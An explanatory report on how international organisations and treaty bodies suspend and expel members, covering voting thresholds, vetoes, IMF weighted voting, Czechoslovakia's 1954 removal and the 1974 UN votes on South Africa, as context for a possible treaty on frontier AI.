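# Decision rules and vetoes over the sanction and expulsion of members in international bodies, and in treaties on frontier AI

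## How international bodies sanction, suspend and expel members

When a member breaks their rules, international organisations and treaty commissions can take away some or all of the benefits of membership, such as a vote, a loan or a seat at meetings, and as a last resort can expel the member. The other members usually make that decision, under rules that vary widely. Some bodies require only a majority, while in others the accused state (the member whose punishment is being decided) has a vote on its own case or an ally that can block the punishment.

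The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) sets the rules for fishing in the Southern Ocean. According to Dialogue Earth's *Controversy over Russian vessel in Antarctica reveals CCAMLR shortcomings*, a New Zealand patrol aircraft photographed a Russian ship, the *Palmer*, fishing in closed waters on 1 January 2020. New Zealand asked Russia to investigate, as the commission's procedure provides, and later proposed adding the ship to the commission's blacklist for illegal fishing. In October 2020, the members blacklisted the Panamanian-flagged *Nika* but could not reach consensus on the *Palmer*, according to New Zealand's report to the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT).

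Russia attended that meeting as a member, but Panama is not among the members listed as present in CCAMLR's *Report of the Thirty-ninth Meeting of the Commission* (2020). Because the commission decided by consensus, Russia alone could have kept the *Palmer* off the list by objecting. The members agreed to form an online group to exchange information about the allegations, but nobody formed it, according to a later New Zealand paper for CCAMLR. New Zealand understood that Russia was still investigating its own ship.

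Two ships are weak evidence, and the case against the *Nika* may simply have been clearer. Blacklisting also penalises a ship without affecting the member's own rights. But the rule let the accused state take part in judging its own case, and the commission still decides by consensus. Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025) attributes the failure to agree on new marine protected areas that year to Russian and Chinese vetoes.

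### Organisations, treaty bodies and membership sanctions

States usually create an international organisation by treaty. It has at least one organ and, according to *Suspension and expulsion of states from international organisations* (Mańko, 2023), a will distinct from that of its members. A treaty body is a commission, conference or committee that states set up to run one treaty. The distinction is not sharp, and CCAMLR, which has its own secretariat, could be classed as either. It matters more whether a treaty has any organ that can take decisions about a member, because without one the parties must rely on the general law of treaties.

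A membership sanction takes away rights or benefits that come with membership. Buscemi's *Membership sanctions* (2025) describes a range from interrupted services to expulsion. Buscemi's earlier *Outcasting the Aggressor* grades the measures that organisations took against Russia between February and June 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. These measures make a convenient catalogue because many organisations acted at once and chose different ones.

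| Sanction | What the member loses | Example from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of some rights of participation | Votes, invitations or seats in certain organs | The International Labour Organization (ILO) stopped inviting Russia to meetings where it had a choice |
| Loss of services | Loans, projects, technical help | The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development stopped new financing |
| Suspension | Some or all membership rights for a time, while obligations normally continue | The Nuclear Energy Agency of the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies, suspended Russia |
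| Expulsion | Membership itself | The Council of Europe ended Russia's membership |

Some measures fit none of these labels. The Danube Commission, which oversees shipping on the river, refused the credentials of every Russian representative and kept them out of its meetings. This had much the same effect as suspending Russia, which the Commission never formally did. The word "exclusion" covers suspension, expulsion and measures like this.

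### The six parts of a decision rule

Six questions settle how hard it is to exclude a member.

1. Who may start the procedure? In the *Palmer* case one member could. In the European Union, a comparison by the University of Toronto shows, the finding of a serious breach needs a proposal from a third of the members or from the Commission, the EU's executive.
2. Who may vote? It may be the whole membership, a smaller council, or everyone except the accused state. The Arab League leaves out the state concerned when it decides on expulsion.
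3. How much does each vote weigh? Many bodies give every member one vote. The World Bank gives more votes to larger shareholders.
4. What is the threshold, and what is the total behind it? Two thirds of all members is a much higher bar than two thirds of those who cast a vote.
5. Does anyone have a veto, the power of a single member to stop the decision? Some treaties grant it by name, as the UN Charter does to the five permanent members of the Security Council, without which the UN can neither suspend nor expel. Elsewhere it results from the threshold: where all must agree, each member has one.
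6. What is the default outcome, that is, what happens if the body fails to decide? Usually the accused state keeps its rights, just as the *Palmer* stayed off the list. Under a reverse decision rule the measure takes effect unless enough members vote to stop it.

People tend to overlook that a voting threshold depends on which members count towards the total, as well as on the fraction required. The World Tourism Organization can suspend a member by a vote of two thirds of the members "present and voting". It published no count of its vote on Russia in April 2022, but press reports cited by Buscemi gave 40 in favour, 11 against and 40 abstentions. Abstentions are excluded under this rule, so the motion passed with 40 of 51 votes, or 78 per cent. If the total had included all 91 members who took part, the same 40 votes would have been 44 per cent and the motion would have failed.

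The same figures illustrate a blocking minority, which is the smallest group of votes that can stop a decision. With 40 members in favour, 21 votes against would have been enough, so Russia would have kept its rights if ten of the 40 abstainers had voted no. Members that vote against action on the accused state, or veto it, are its protecting states. Abstaining under such a rule does not protect the accused state.

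Under unanimity, every member with a vote must support a measure for it to pass, although some bodies disregard abstentions. Under consensus, there is normally no vote. The chair asks whether any member formally objects, and the measure passes if none does. A government that dislikes the measure but does not want to defend the accused state in public can stay silent, so consensus is somewhat easier to reach than unanimity when opposition is half-hearted. The summit of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations decides by consensus when a member breaches the group's charter, as does the African Union's Peace and Security Council when a government has seized power unconstitutionally. If the accused state can take part in the decision and is willing to object, it can block the measure under either rule. Only a majority rule, whether it requires half the votes or a larger share, allows the body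 to act over a determined objection.

### The legal basis for exclusion

The safest ground for excluding a member is an express clause in the founding treaty. However, most organisations, including the European Union, have no power to expel members, as the lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras points out in *The Question of Expelling Recalcitrant Member States* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2022).

The Council of Europe, an organisation for human rights and democracy, can suspend and expel members under Article 8 of its Statute. Its Committee of Ministers may suspend the representation of a member that has seriously violated the organisation's principles and may ask it to withdraw. If the member refuses, the Committee may end its membership. Magliveras objects that the accused state has no right of reply or appeal under Article 8. He also doubts that the Committee followed the prescribed steps when it removed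 Russia in March 2022, since it had not first asked Russia to withdraw. Steininger (2021) found that three regional human rights systems could all suspend or expel members but were reluctant to do so, out of concern for the country's population and civil society.

Lawyers disagree about whether an international body may expel a member if its founding document has no expulsion clause. The 1948 Charter of the Organization of American States had none. In 1962, after the Cuban revolution, the members' foreign ministers declared that Cuba's government had "placed itself outside the inter-American system", and the organisation excluded it. Some members rejected this reading of the Charter. The jurist C. G. Fenwick defended it, arguing that an organisation has an implied right to expel a member that violates its founding document. *Suspension and Expulsion of Members of the Council of Europe* (Dzehtsiarou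 and Coffey, 2019) leaves the question open and concludes only that an expulsion is far more legitimate when the founding document expressly allows it.

The case against an implied power to sanction members starts from the principle that an organisation has the authority its members conferred on it by treaty. Buscemi accepts that a power to suspend a member completely arguably includes the lesser power to suspend some of its rights. But she finds it difficult to infer a power to impose sanctions from a treaty that does not mention them. Members can amend the treaty to add that power, as some organisations did to exclude apartheid South Africa.

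The law of countermeasures, which lets the victim of a wrongful act respond with steps that would otherwise be unlawful, is another possible basis for sanctions. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, left organisations very little room to use it. Its draft articles on the responsibility of international organisations allow a countermeasure against a member only if it is consistent with the organisation's own rules and no other appropriate means are available. Some scholars accept only the sanctions that an organisation's rules provide for, while others hold that general international law fills the gap where those rules are silent.

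In 2022 several organisations took measures against Russia although it was unsettled whether their rules allowed them to. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, whose convention allows members to lose rights only for unpaid dues, suspended Russia by 18 votes to 1 with 1 abstention. The Danube Commission had no provision on suspension, but excluded Russia's delegates by 9 votes to 1 with 1 abstention. The ILO cut off most technical cooperation with Russia by 42 votes to 2 with 8 abstentions. Buscemi thinks a court is unlikely ever to rule on such measures, because political organs control the whole process and the excluded member has no formal way to appeal.

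The lack of an express clause in the treaty therefore gave Russia a respectable legal argument but almost no protection. The voting rule mattered more, because if the marine science council or the Danube Commission had required consensus, the single vote against would have blocked the action against Russia even with an express clause.

### Article 60 of the Vienna Convention

If a treaty has neither a relevant clause nor an organ that can act, its parties can turn to the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the general rules on treaties. Article 60 sets out what parties may do after a "material breach", which means repudiating the treaty without legal justification or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose (FCDO, 1980).

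The International Law Commission, which drafted the article, chose "material" over "fundamental" because an ancillary provision can also be essential to making a treaty work, according to its commentary in the United Nations record of the treaty conference. On that reasoning, a state that refuses inspections could be in material breach of an arms treaty even if nobody can prove that it has built a weapon.

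For treaties with more than two parties, Article 60 allows three reactions. Under paragraph 2(a), the other parties may unanimously agree to suspend or end the treaty, either between themselves and the defaulting state or among all parties. The defaulting state has no vote, but any other party can protect it by refusing to agree. In a treaty with 100 parties, the other 99 must all agree. Only this reaction resembles expulsion.

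Under paragraph 2(b), any party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the defaulting state without anyone else's consent. It cannot end the treaty because, in the Commission's view, the other parties' interests also count and suspension normally gives the injured state enough protection.

The Commission wrote paragraph 2(c) with disarmament in mind. Suppose ten states promise one another not to build a weapon and one of them builds it. A threatened neighbour gains nothing from suspending the treaty towards the violator alone, because arming itself would still break its promise to the other eight. Paragraph 2(c) therefore lets any party suspend the treaty with respect to itself when a breach radically changes every party's position in this way. This protects the neighbour but does not restrain the violator, and if several parties use it, the treaty effectively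 ends.

This process is slow. Under Article 65, a party must notify the others of what it proposes and, except in cases of special urgency, give them at least three months to object. Any other party, including the accused state, may object, and the parties must then seek a peaceful settlement. If they have not reached one after twelve months, a party to the dispute can start conciliation. Some members of the Commission feared that states would allege breaches merely to escape their obligations, and wanted compulsory referral to the International Court of Justice. The Convention does not provide for this in disputes over breach.

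It is doubtful whether Article 60 can be used to expel a member from an organisation. Mańko reports that some experts think it can, because an organisation rests on a treaty like any other. A United Nations summary record shows that, during the drafting, one member of the Commission supported leaving the founding treaties of organisations out of the draft altogether. The final Convention does cover them, but without prejudice to the organisation's own rules. Buscemi notes that Article 60 exists to restore a balance between parties when one has stopped performing, whereas membership sanctions aim to coerce. Buscemi also finds it unclear whether the organisation itself may invoke a right that belongs to the parties, and whether a war breaches, for example, a convention on marine science. Paragraph 2(a) also requires unanimity, so a state that blocks a member's exclusion under the organisation's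 own rules could block it under Article 60 too.

### Why the question arises for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few states, above all the United States and China, hold most of the capability to build them, so a treaty limiting these systems would depend on the members that are hardest to outvote. Expelling one of them could also defeat the treaty's purpose. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, ending a treaty normally releases the parties from any duty to keep performing it, so a state expelled in this way would keep its AI systems but no longer be obliged to limit them.

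## How thresholds and voting weights determine who can be excluded

Whether the other members can exclude a state depends on the voting threshold, the state's own share of the votes, and the share held by states that protect it. The organisation's rules usually fix the first two, while the third changes from case to case.

### The condition for exclusion

Call the threshold *q*, the accused state's share of all votes *t*, and the protecting states' share *f*. Suppose that the accused state may vote and that the threshold applies to all the votes in the organisation. At most 1 − *t* − *f* of the votes can then support exclusion, and this has to reach *q*. Exclusion is therefore possible only if:

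*t* + *f* ≤ 1 − *q*

Under a two-thirds threshold, a state can be excluded only if it and the states protecting it together hold no more than a third of the votes. More generally, if a decision needs a share *q* of all votes, any state with a share greater than 1 − *q* has a veto. China holds 26.4 per cent of the votes in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026). It could therefore block alone any decision there that needed more than 73.6 per cent of all votes.

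If the accused state may not vote, as when the Arab League decides on expulsion, and its votes also drop out of the total, only 1 − *t* remains, and supporters need the fraction *q* of that smaller total. They can still muster at most 1 − *t* − *f*, so the condition becomes:

*f* ≤ (1 − *q*)(1 − *t*)

Compared with the first condition, the other members can now overcome an extra *qt* of protecting votes, so barring a state from voting matters most when its share is large and the threshold is high. Barring it has no effect if its votes still count toward the total, because supporters of the measure then need as many votes as before.

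Where members have equal votes, *qt* is less than one vote at any threshold short of unanimity. In a hypothetical assembly of twelve members that needs two thirds of its membership to expel, expulsion takes eight votes when everyone votes. Without the accused state, two thirds of the remaining eleven is 7.33, so expulsion still takes eight votes. In either case, four states protecting the accused can block expulsion.

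Under a unanimity rule, an accused state that loses its vote also loses its veto, but any one other state can still block its exclusion, as under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

### What abstentions do

Suppose that six of the twelve members vote to expel, the accused state and one ally vote against, and four abstain. As with the World Tourism Organization's vote on Russia, the result depends on whether the required two-thirds is counted from votes cast or from all members. Six votes are enough out of eight cast but two short out of twelve members.

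When the threshold is a share of all members, an abstention helps the accused state as much as a vote against exclusion, so *f* includes abstainers. When it is a share of votes cast, abstentions reduce the total instead. If a share *a* of the members abstains, exclusion needs *t* + *f* ≤ (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*), where *f* now includes only the states that vote against. In the invented assembly, the limit is 2.67 votes, and the accused state and its ally have two, so the exclusion passes. Two of the four abstainers would have had to vote against it to block it, making the result six to four.

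One organisation can count some majorities against the votes cast and others against total voting power. The original Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) required only a majority of votes cast for ordinary decisions. Forcing a member out required the support of a majority of the governors, one from each member, who together held a majority of the total voting power.

### The International Monetary Fund

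The International Monetary Fund weights its members' votes by quota, the amount that each commits to the Fund. The original formula gave every member 250 votes plus one for each $100,000 of its quota. The United States, the largest contributor, now has about 16.5 per cent of the votes. A body could weight votes by another measure, such as trade or computing power, in the same way.

Since November 1992, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has had to take three steps to remove a member that breaks its obligations, according to its document *The Third Amendment*. It may first declare the member ineligible to use its general resources. The Articles name no special majority for this step. If the member persists for a reasonable period, the Fund can suspend its voting rights with 70 per cent of the total voting power. After a further reasonable period, a majority of the governors, holding 85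 per cent of the total voting power, can require the member to withdraw. Before each step, the member has a right to state its case orally and in writing.

A suspended member's votes no longer count towards total voting power, so the second step reduces the total used in the third. GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions* puts the American share at roughly 16 per cent and concludes that the country has an effective veto wherever the Fund needs 85 per cent. This is correct for the removal of any other member, because the remaining votes fall short of 85 per cent, but not for the removal of the United States itself, whose suspended votes would be excluded from the total.

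| Decision on the United States | Threshold | Do its own votes count in the total? | Share of all votes its protecting states need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of voting rights | 70% | Yes | More than 13.5% |
| Compulsory withdrawal after suspension | 85% | No | More than 12.5% |
| Compulsory withdrawal if no suspension had to come first | 85% | Yes | None |

The first figure is the 30 per cent of votes that blocks a suspension, minus the 16.5 per cent that the United States holds. The second is 15 per cent of the 83.5 per cent of votes that remain once the United States has lost its own. Under the rule in the last row, which the IMF does not have, the United States could veto its own removal alone.

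The United States is well protected because a few of the larger shareholders could supply the 13.5 per cent of the votes it would need, but it depends on their support. A member with 1 per cent of the votes would need support from states holding more than 29 per cent to escape suspension. The gap is much smaller at the final step, where that member would need 14.9 per cent from other states and the United States would need 12.5 per cent.

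Ninety-five governors could also stop the final step, a member's removal, even if their countries held very few votes. The IMF has 191 members, according to its membership page, and a suspended member's governor leaves office, so 190 governors remain. Removal requires a majority of them, or 96.

The 85 per cent threshold also protects the voting weights. The IMF's *Special Voting Majorities for Selected Financial Decisions* (2016) lists quota changes among the decisions that need this majority, so the United States can veto any redistribution that would remove its veto. The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States has let its share fall to make room for new members and reduce its financial commitment, but has kept its veto over major decisions.

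China's share of the world economy rose from 3.6 per cent in 2000 to 17.7 per cent in 2024, but it ranks third in votes, behind Japan. If its voting share matched its share of world output, it too could block decisions that need an 85 per cent majority.

The latest quota review will not bring that about, because it would raise every member's quota by 50 per cent without redistributing votes (*Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos, mas também precisam*, 2026). The Fund approved the review in 2023, but by April 2026 it had not taken effect and the US Congress had yet to approve it (Fitzgerald, *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop*, 2026).

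### Czechoslovakia's removal in 1954

The IMF's *Becoming a Universal Institution*, a chapter of its official history, describes Czechoslovakia as the only member that the Fund had forced to withdraw by 1989. The dispute began when Czechoslovakia refused to supply the economic data required for consultations that the Fund had opened in 1952 with members whose currencies were not yet convertible.

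On 1 June 1953 the Czechoslovak government carried out a currency reform and changed the exchange rate from 50 to 7.20 korunas per dollar. It informed the IMF the next day, although the Articles of Agreement required it to consult the Fund first. According to Štiková (2009), which draws on Czech central bank archives, the government argued that the new rate could not affect other members because the state planned all its foreign trade. It later supplied some of the missing data but withheld figures on trade, national income and prices on grounds of national security.

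In November 1953 the Executive Board, which runs the Fund day to day, declared Czechoslovakia ineligible to use the Fund's resources. The American director pressed for a harsher penalty, and by mid-1954 he was proposing expulsion. Czechoslovakia argued that a member fails in its obligations only if it has no justification, and that only the Czechoslovak government could judge what endangered the country's security. The Board rejected both arguments.

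On 28 September 1954 the IMF's Board of Governors required Czechoslovakia to withdraw at the end of the year unless it supplied the required information and entered into consultations by then. The Fund's *Annual Report 1955* reproduces the resolution. Czechoslovakia did neither, and its membership ended on 31 December. It did not accept that date, and officially treated its membership as ending with the notice of voluntary withdrawal it sent the Fund in May 1955.

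This case is weak evidence of how the present rules work. The 1954 decision required only a majority of the governors, holding a majority of the total voting power, and Czechoslovakia was a small member. Its quota of $125 million gave it 1,500 votes, about 1.5 per cent of the total. To remain a member, it would have needed the support of states with about 48.5 per cent of the votes, or of enough governors to deny the motion a majority. Under today's rules, supporting states with more than 28.5 per cent could have blocked its suspension, and those with a little under 15 per cent could then have blocked its removal.

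Czechoslovakia rejoined the IMF in September 1990. When its communist government asked about membership in 1989, IMF staff discouraged it from applying because the United States and other main creditor countries would have opposed the application. A state needs its opponents' votes to rejoin, so they can keep it out long after the original complaint.

### Measuring voting power

Vote shares can be a poor guide to influence. If one member has 51 per cent of the votes and the body decides by simple majority, the other members' votes cannot change the outcome. In 1954 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed a measure of influence that takes the threshold into account.

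When members join a coalition in favour of a motion one at a time, the pivotal member is the one whose arrival turns the coalition from a losing one into a winning one. A member's Shapley-Shubik index is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which it is pivotal. Each order has exactly one pivotal member, so the indices of all members add up to 1.

The UN Security Council has five permanent members with a veto and ten elected members without one, and a substantive decision needs nine votes. The usual calculation assumes that each permanent member either supports the motion or vetoes it. An elected member is then pivotal only if it arrives ninth, after all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected ones. There are 84 ways to choose those three. The eight members who arrive first can do so in 8! orders (8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1), and the six who arrive last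 in 6! orders. Out of the 15! possible orders for the whole Council, the elected member's index is:

84 × 8! × 6! / 15! ≈ 0.0019

The ten elected members together have just under 0.019, and the five permanent members share the rest equally. Each permanent member has about 0.196, roughly 105 times as much as an elected member.

Raising a threshold can give a large member a veto and still lower its index. Suppose A has 40 votes and B, C and D have 20 each. If a motion needs 51 votes, A is pivotal whenever it arrives second or third, so its index is one half, but it has no veto because the other three can pass a motion without it. If a motion needs 81 votes, every member has a veto and an index of one quarter.

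The same thing happens at the IMF. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites the economist Dennis Leech's finding that the United States has much more power in the Fund than its share of the votes. American power also falls steeply as the required majority rises, and Leech argued that the 85 per cent rule severely limits the Fund's ability to take decisions. A state that mainly fears being accused may accept that loss to have a veto, but one that mainly wants to punish others may not.

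The index also treats every order of arrival as equally likely, so it ignores alliances. At a threshold of 85 per cent, a member with 6 per cent of the votes has no veto, but three such members who always vote together hold 18 per cent and have one. The index calculated for each of them separately stays the same. In an exclusion case, the accused state will vote no if it can, and most of its allies are known in advance. The condition based on *t* and *f* is therefore more useful than the index for predicting the result.

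Thresholds and voting weights also don't capture influence exercised without a vote. The IMF's Executive Board seldom takes formal votes and tries to reach consensus, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). Several studies cited by the Congressional Research Service suggest that American allies get more favourable IMF programmes than other countries. GZERO Media reports that the Fund scaled back its work on climate and gender under pressure from the Trump administration.

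### Why states accept different rules

*The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, gives the classic explanation of why people choose one voting threshold over another. It concerns citizens choosing a constitution, but the argument also applies to states. A higher threshold reduces the harm members can expect from being outvoted, and unanimity eliminates it. But a higher threshold also makes decisions take more time and effort, and sharply more near unanimity, because the last few members can demand concessions in return for their consent.

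The best threshold is the one at which the sum of the two costs is lowest. Simple majority has no special status in this account. The best threshold can also vary by decision, with a higher one for decisions that could seriously harm a member.

A government considering rules on exclusion has to allow for being accused itself and for being harmed by other states' violations. If it expects to be accused, it will worry most about being outvoted and want a high threshold. If it expects to be harmed, it will worry more that the body will fail to act. A powerful state will want the power to block decisions without giving every other member the same power, and weighted voting can allow this.

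Intelsat, an international consortium for communications satellites, shows how states bargain over voting thresholds. The United States could have built the system alone, but it wanted the public-relations benefits of an international organisation and gave up some control in return. According to Forethought, the compromise in the interim agreements was that important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, which required some European support. After 60 days the extra requirement dropped to 8.5 per cent, which the United States could get without any European member.

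The political scientists Blake and Payton collected data on the voting rules of roughly 300 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. According to Forethought, about 45 per cent used majority voting, 35 per cent unanimity and 20 per cent weighted voting. Smaller organisations and those concerned with security were more likely to choose unanimity, while the founders' level of democracy made no significant difference.

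The first two findings fit Buchanan and Tullock's argument, because unanimity is easier to reach with fewer members and being outvoted on security can do a member great harm. But Forethought calls its review a rough note and drew much of it from conversations with language models, so the figures deserve some caution.

They also reveal little about how hard it is to exclude a member. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans point out in *Insuring the weak* that Blake and Payton's "majority" category covers every body with equal votes, whether it requires a simple majority or a larger one. Many organisations also use different thresholds for different decisions. The World Health Organization, for example, takes ordinary decisions by majority but needs a two-thirds majority to suspend a member.

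Buchanan and Tullock's citizens have a government to enforce what they decide, and states do not. Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli built a model around this difference in 2006. States in the model meet repeatedly to decide on joint action, and a state that loses a vote can defy the result. It complies only if future cooperation is worth more to it than what it would gain by defiance. In simplified form, let *c* be the cost of complying with an unwelcome decision and *v* the value of cooperation in each later period. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that the state gives to each period relative to the one before. The state complies if:

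*c* ≤ *δv* / (1 − *δ*)

If a state loses five times as much by complying as it gains from cooperation in one period, majority voting is self-enforcing only when states care enough about the future, with a discount factor *δ* of at least 5/6. Otherwise, outvoted states would defy the majority, and the members do better with unanimity, which never requires a state to carry out something it opposed.

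Exclusion differs from the joint action in this model because the other members can carry out much of it themselves. The IMF can stop lending to a member, or stop counting its votes, without that member's help. But the threat of exclusion changes the accused state's behaviour only if the state values membership enough.

Membership was worth little to Czechoslovakia, which had drawn only $6 million from the Fund, in 1948. Štiková reports that its government publicly dismissed membership as bringing practically no benefit. The governors' resolution ended the country's membership but did not get the Fund the missing figures.

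States that expect to be outvoted can also insist on a right to leave. Daßler and colleagues studied organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses were more common under majority or weighted voting than under unanimity. In their model, stronger members can later adopt policies that take back some of what a weak state gained by joining. If the weak state can leave freely, the others cannot take more than it gained without driving it out.

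The same reasoning implies a limit on sanctions, because a state can leave if a penalty harms it more than membership benefits it. Under the IMF's original Articles, a member's withdrawal took effect the day the Fund received its notice, and Poland left in 1950. Czechoslovakia could also have left at any point in the dispute. Its officials discussed leaving, but in 1952 they still saw some economic advantage in staying, because IMF membership was linked to their country's place in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade.

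## The United Nations veto over exclusion, and the routes around it

Any one of the five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block the suspension or expulsion of any United Nations member, including itself. The UN has never suspended or expelled a member under the Charter articles that provide for it. But its General Assembly, where every member has one vote, has shut out South Africa's delegation, given China's seat to a different government, refused to let a new Yugoslav state inherit the old one's seat, and suspended Libya and Russia from the Human Rights Council.

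### What the Charter requires

Under Article 5 of the Charter, the General Assembly may suspend a member only after the Security Council has taken "preventive or enforcement action" against it, such as economic sanctions or military measures, and has then recommended suspension. The Assembly decides by two thirds of the members present and voting, the majority that Article 18 requires for important questions. Expulsion under Article 6 requires no earlier enforcement action, but the member must have "persistently violated" the Charter's principles. Expulsion also requires a Council recommendation followed by a two-thirds vote in the Assembly.

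The recommendation needs the Council's usual nine votes, and a permanent member can abstain without blocking it. Any permanent member can block a suspension by vetoing either the recommendation or the enforcement action that has to come first.

A permanent member that faces expulsion can veto it. Article 27(3) obliges a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but only on decisions under Chapter VI of the Charter, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and under Article 52(3), on settlement through regional bodies. The duty does not cover Articles 5 and 6, which belong to Chapter II, on membership, or enforcement action under Chapter VII. Members could extend it only by amending the Charter, which under Article 108 needs ratification by all five permanent members. Even then, the accused state's allies among the five could still use their vetoes.

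The veto also affects a state's return. Only the Security Council can restore a suspended member's rights, so one permanent member could prolong a suspension indefinitely. An expelled state would have to apply as a new member, and the Assembly can admit new members only on the Council's recommendation.

According to the United Nations repertory of practice, neither the Council nor the Assembly started proceedings under Article 5 for most of the 1970s, although many members demanded them against South Africa. In September 1975 Mexico also asked for a Council meeting to recommend suspending Spain, then under Franco's dictatorship.

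### The triple veto on South Africa's expulsion

South Africa was a founding member of the UN. From 1948 its government built apartheid, a system of racial separation and white rule. By 1974 it was also occupying Namibia unlawfully and supporting the white minority government of Southern Rhodesia, which was under mandatory UN sanctions.

The attempt to remove it began with its credentials, the document in which a head of state, head of government or foreign minister names a country's delegates to the Assembly. A nine-member Credentials Committee checks these documents, and the Assembly then approves or rejects the committee's report. According to SAC-M's *Myanmar's Representation in the UN* (2021), a briefing by a group of independent experts, the Assembly's president proposes the nine members each year and by custom always includes China, Russia and the United States. These three states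 have no veto on the committee.

From 1970 the Assembly rejected South Africa's credentials every year by amending the Credentials Committee's report, but the delegates kept their seats. On 27 September 1974 the committee itself rejected the credentials by 5 votes to 3, with 1 abstention. Three days later the Assembly approved the committee's report by 98 votes to 23, with 14 abstentions (*2248th Plenary Meeting*, United Nations, 1974). South Africa's foreign minister had signed the credentials, and the British representative said nobody had suggested they were out of order. Nigeria's representative said the issue was less one of procedure or law than of "logic and morality".

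On the same day the Assembly asked the Security Council to review South Africa's relationship with the UN. The request passed with 125 votes in favour, and only South Africa voted against. The nine that abstained included the United States, Britain and France, reported Kohn, in *N.Z. votes on South Africa's position in U.N.*

The Council took up the matter on 18 October, and Cameroon, Iraq, Kenya and Mauritania proposed expelling South Africa under Article 6. Kenya set out the case at the *Eighteen Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (United Nations, 1974). Its representative, Mr Maina, said that South Africa had ignored nearly thirty years of resolutions and refused to cooperate with a UN commission of the 1950s. He argued that admission gave a state no right to permanent membership, and that South Africa would not have been able to join had it applied in 1974. Five days earlier, the South African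 representative had told the Council that his country had discriminatory laws but denied that they amounted to racialism.

Britain and France condemned apartheid but opposed expulsion on practical grounds. Britain argued that expulsion would free the South African government from outside pressure, strengthen its most illiberal supporters and do nothing for the black majority. France doubted that it would bring Namibia closer to independence. Both feared the precedent, and the British representative suggested that an Israeli reading the debate would see the danger. They proposed instead that the Council condemn South Africa's conduct and have the Secretary-General negotiate with its government, then reconsider the question after a deadline. Maina replied that their text had arrived only on the afternoon before the vote and offered more "empty words".

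On 30 October, ten members voted to expel South Africa, the three Western permanent members voted against, and Austria and Costa Rica abstained, according to the United Nations record. Ten votes would have been enough without the vetoes. The representative of Cameroon, who chaired the meeting, said South Africa was now a member "only because of the veto power".

During the debate, some speakers argued that the Western permanent members should stand aside in this case. Britain's representative, Ivor Richard, replied that the Charter gave them their role and that the argument amounted to disqualifying anyone who might disagree. He also claimed that the expected veto had allowed other members to take positions they might have avoided if the decision had been theirs. His point is sound, though he had an obvious interest in making it. A government risks little by voting for a measure it knows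 will fail, so the ten votes do not prove that ten governments would have expelled South Africa if it had been up to them.

### Barring the delegation without the Council

The Assembly had rejected the credentials of a member that the Council would not expel. On 12 November, Tanzania's representative, Salim, speaking for the African states, asked the Assembly's president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika of Algeria, what the rejection meant for the member's delegation.

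On 11 November 1970 the UN's Legal Counsel had advised an earlier Assembly president, Edvard Hambro, that the Assembly has to choose between rival governments when they claim the same seat. But if there is no rival and the credentials are in order, rejecting them to keep a member out of meetings amounts to suspending it. Under Article 5, suspension requires enforcement action, a recommendation from the Council and a two-thirds vote of the Assembly, and a vote on credentials meets none of these conditions. Hambro therefore treated the rejection of credentials as a solemn warning that left the delegates in their seats, and his successors did the same.

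Bouteflika gave his ruling and reasons at the *2281st Plenary Meeting* (United Nations, 1974). He argued that Hambro's view had depended on the wording of the amendment adopted in 1970, whereas in 1974 the Credentials Committee had itself refused the credentials. Under the Assembly's rule 29, a representative whose admission a member has challenged sits provisionally until the Assembly decides. The rule does not make clear what happens after a decision against the representative. Bouteflika inferred from the yearly rejections that the Assembly would refuse any delegation the South African government sent, and concluded that the Assembly was refusing to let the delegation take part in its work. He did not rule on South Africa's status as a member, which he accepted was a matter for the Council.

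The American representative, John Scali, challenged the ruling. He said the Assembly might be master of its own procedure, but no majority could use that procedure to change the Charter. He added that South Africa was not the only member whose government had not come to power through free elections in which all adults could vote. He also pointed out that the South African delegation had voted in the Assembly since 30 September without objection.

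A simple majority settles a challenge of this kind. The Assembly upheld the ruling by 91 votes to 22 with 19 abstentions, and Uruguay later told the Secretariat that it had meant to vote against. The supporters had 81 per cent of the votes cast, easily enough to meet a two-thirds threshold, so they needed the ruling only to get past the Security Council.

The legal objection seems to have been more than a pretext for protecting South Africa. The United States, Britain and France all made it, but so did countries that had voted against South Africa. Australia had supported expulsion in the Security Council two weeks earlier, but it voted against the ruling because it held that the Credentials Committee may only check which government has sent a delegation. Finland had voted to reject the credentials in September but still thought that excluding the delegation was inconsistent with the Charter.

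Supporters of the ruling answered that the Assembly was applying its own rules, and one cited Article 21, which lets the Assembly adopt its own rules of procedure. Article 21 was the most promising basis available, because the articles on suspension and expulsion make any Assembly action depend on the Security Council, as McWhinney points out in *Credentials of State Delegations to the U.N.* (1976). China's representative argued that the Assembly had already acted independently in 1971, when it unseated Chiang Kai-shek's government over the resistance of "a certain permanent member".

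The Legal Counsel had the better argument, and Bouteflika's own reasoning supports it. If the Assembly would reject every delegation a government could send, it objects to the government rather than to the delegates or their documents, and is in effect withdrawing a right of membership. The strongest point in the ruling's favour is that it concerned only the Assembly's own meetings. South Africa had no court in which to challenge the ruling, so the majority's reading prevailed.

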